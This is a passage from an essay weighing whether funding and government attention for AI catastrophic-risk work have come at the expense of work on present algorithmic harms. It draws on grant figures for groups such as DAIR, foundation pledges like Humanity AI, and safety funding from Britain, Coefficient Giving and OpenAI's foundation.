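The American government returned to frontier risks in 2026, prompted by the ability of Anthropic's Mythos to find software flaws. The renamed centre, which already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, signed new ones to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. In June Trump set up voluntary reviews of advanced models, and export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to Mythos. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) calls these events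 an unprecedented expansion of federal oversight of frontier AI. This administration was very unlikely to have used the same staff to investigate biased algorithms, so its work on frontier AI displaced little work on present harms.

### Funding

Erich Grunewald collected the earliest figures on funding in 2023, along with the data on internet searches. He listed grants from the Ford and MacArthur foundations to three organisations that work on present harms: the Algorithmic Justice League, AI for the People, and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Timnit Gebru founded. He concluded that raising money did not seem to have become harder for such groups after the alarm about extinction.

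Adding up his figures by the year of the award gives a slightly less cheerful picture:

| Recipient | Awarded in 2021 | Awarded in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic Justice League | $0.57 million | $1.83 million |
| AI for the People | $0.50 million | $0.35 million |
| DAIR | $2.00 million | $1.10 million |
| Total | $3.07 million | $3.28 million |

The total rose by 7%, less than American prices did over the same two years. But DAIR was new in 2021, and new organisations often get unusually large grants. The Algorithmic Justice League's awards more than tripled, and its 2021 grant covered five years, while its 2023 grants covered two or three. These numbers are too small to support firm conclusions, but they make a sudden collapse in funding very unlikely. Foundations often plan grants months ahead, so a slower change might not have shown up yet.

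Foundations then made larger commitments. On 1 November 2023, the day the Bletchley summit opened, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms and the public interest. Kamala Harris, then the US vice-president, promoted the pledge in a speech in London. She argued that when a faulty algorithm causes an old man to lose his health cover, that is existential for him. She had an audience for that argument because of the summit. In October 2025 ten foundations, including several from the first group, launched Humanity AI, with $500 million over five years for work on how AI affects people's jobs, education, culture and democracy. That is $100 million a year, far more than the grants in Grunewald's list, though some of the money might have gone to similar causes anyway.

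Funding for work on catastrophic risk has grown too. Open Philanthropy, long the largest donor in the field and now called Coefficient Giving, offered about $40 million in a single call for technical safety research in 2025. Britain gave the taskforce that became its safety institute an initial £100 million. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation made the largest commitment in October 2025, pledging $25 billion to health research and "AI resilience", its term for defences against the risks of advanced AI. The foundation did not say how it would divide the money. If 5% went to catastrophic risk, that would be $1.25 billion, two and a half times Humanity AI's $500 million.

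The gap between the two fields may therefore become very wide, which somewhat supports O'Sullivan's worry about young researchers' careers. But little of this money would otherwise have gone to work on present harms. The OpenAI foundation's wealth comes mostly from its stake in OpenAI, and Coefficient Giving's main donors came to AI because they were concerned about catastrophe. The British money is more likely to have been diverted from present harms, since the government could have given £100 million to the regulators who handle discrimination and privacy complaints. But its policy in early 2023 was to ask those regulators to take on AI largely within their existing powers, so it probably would not have given them the money.
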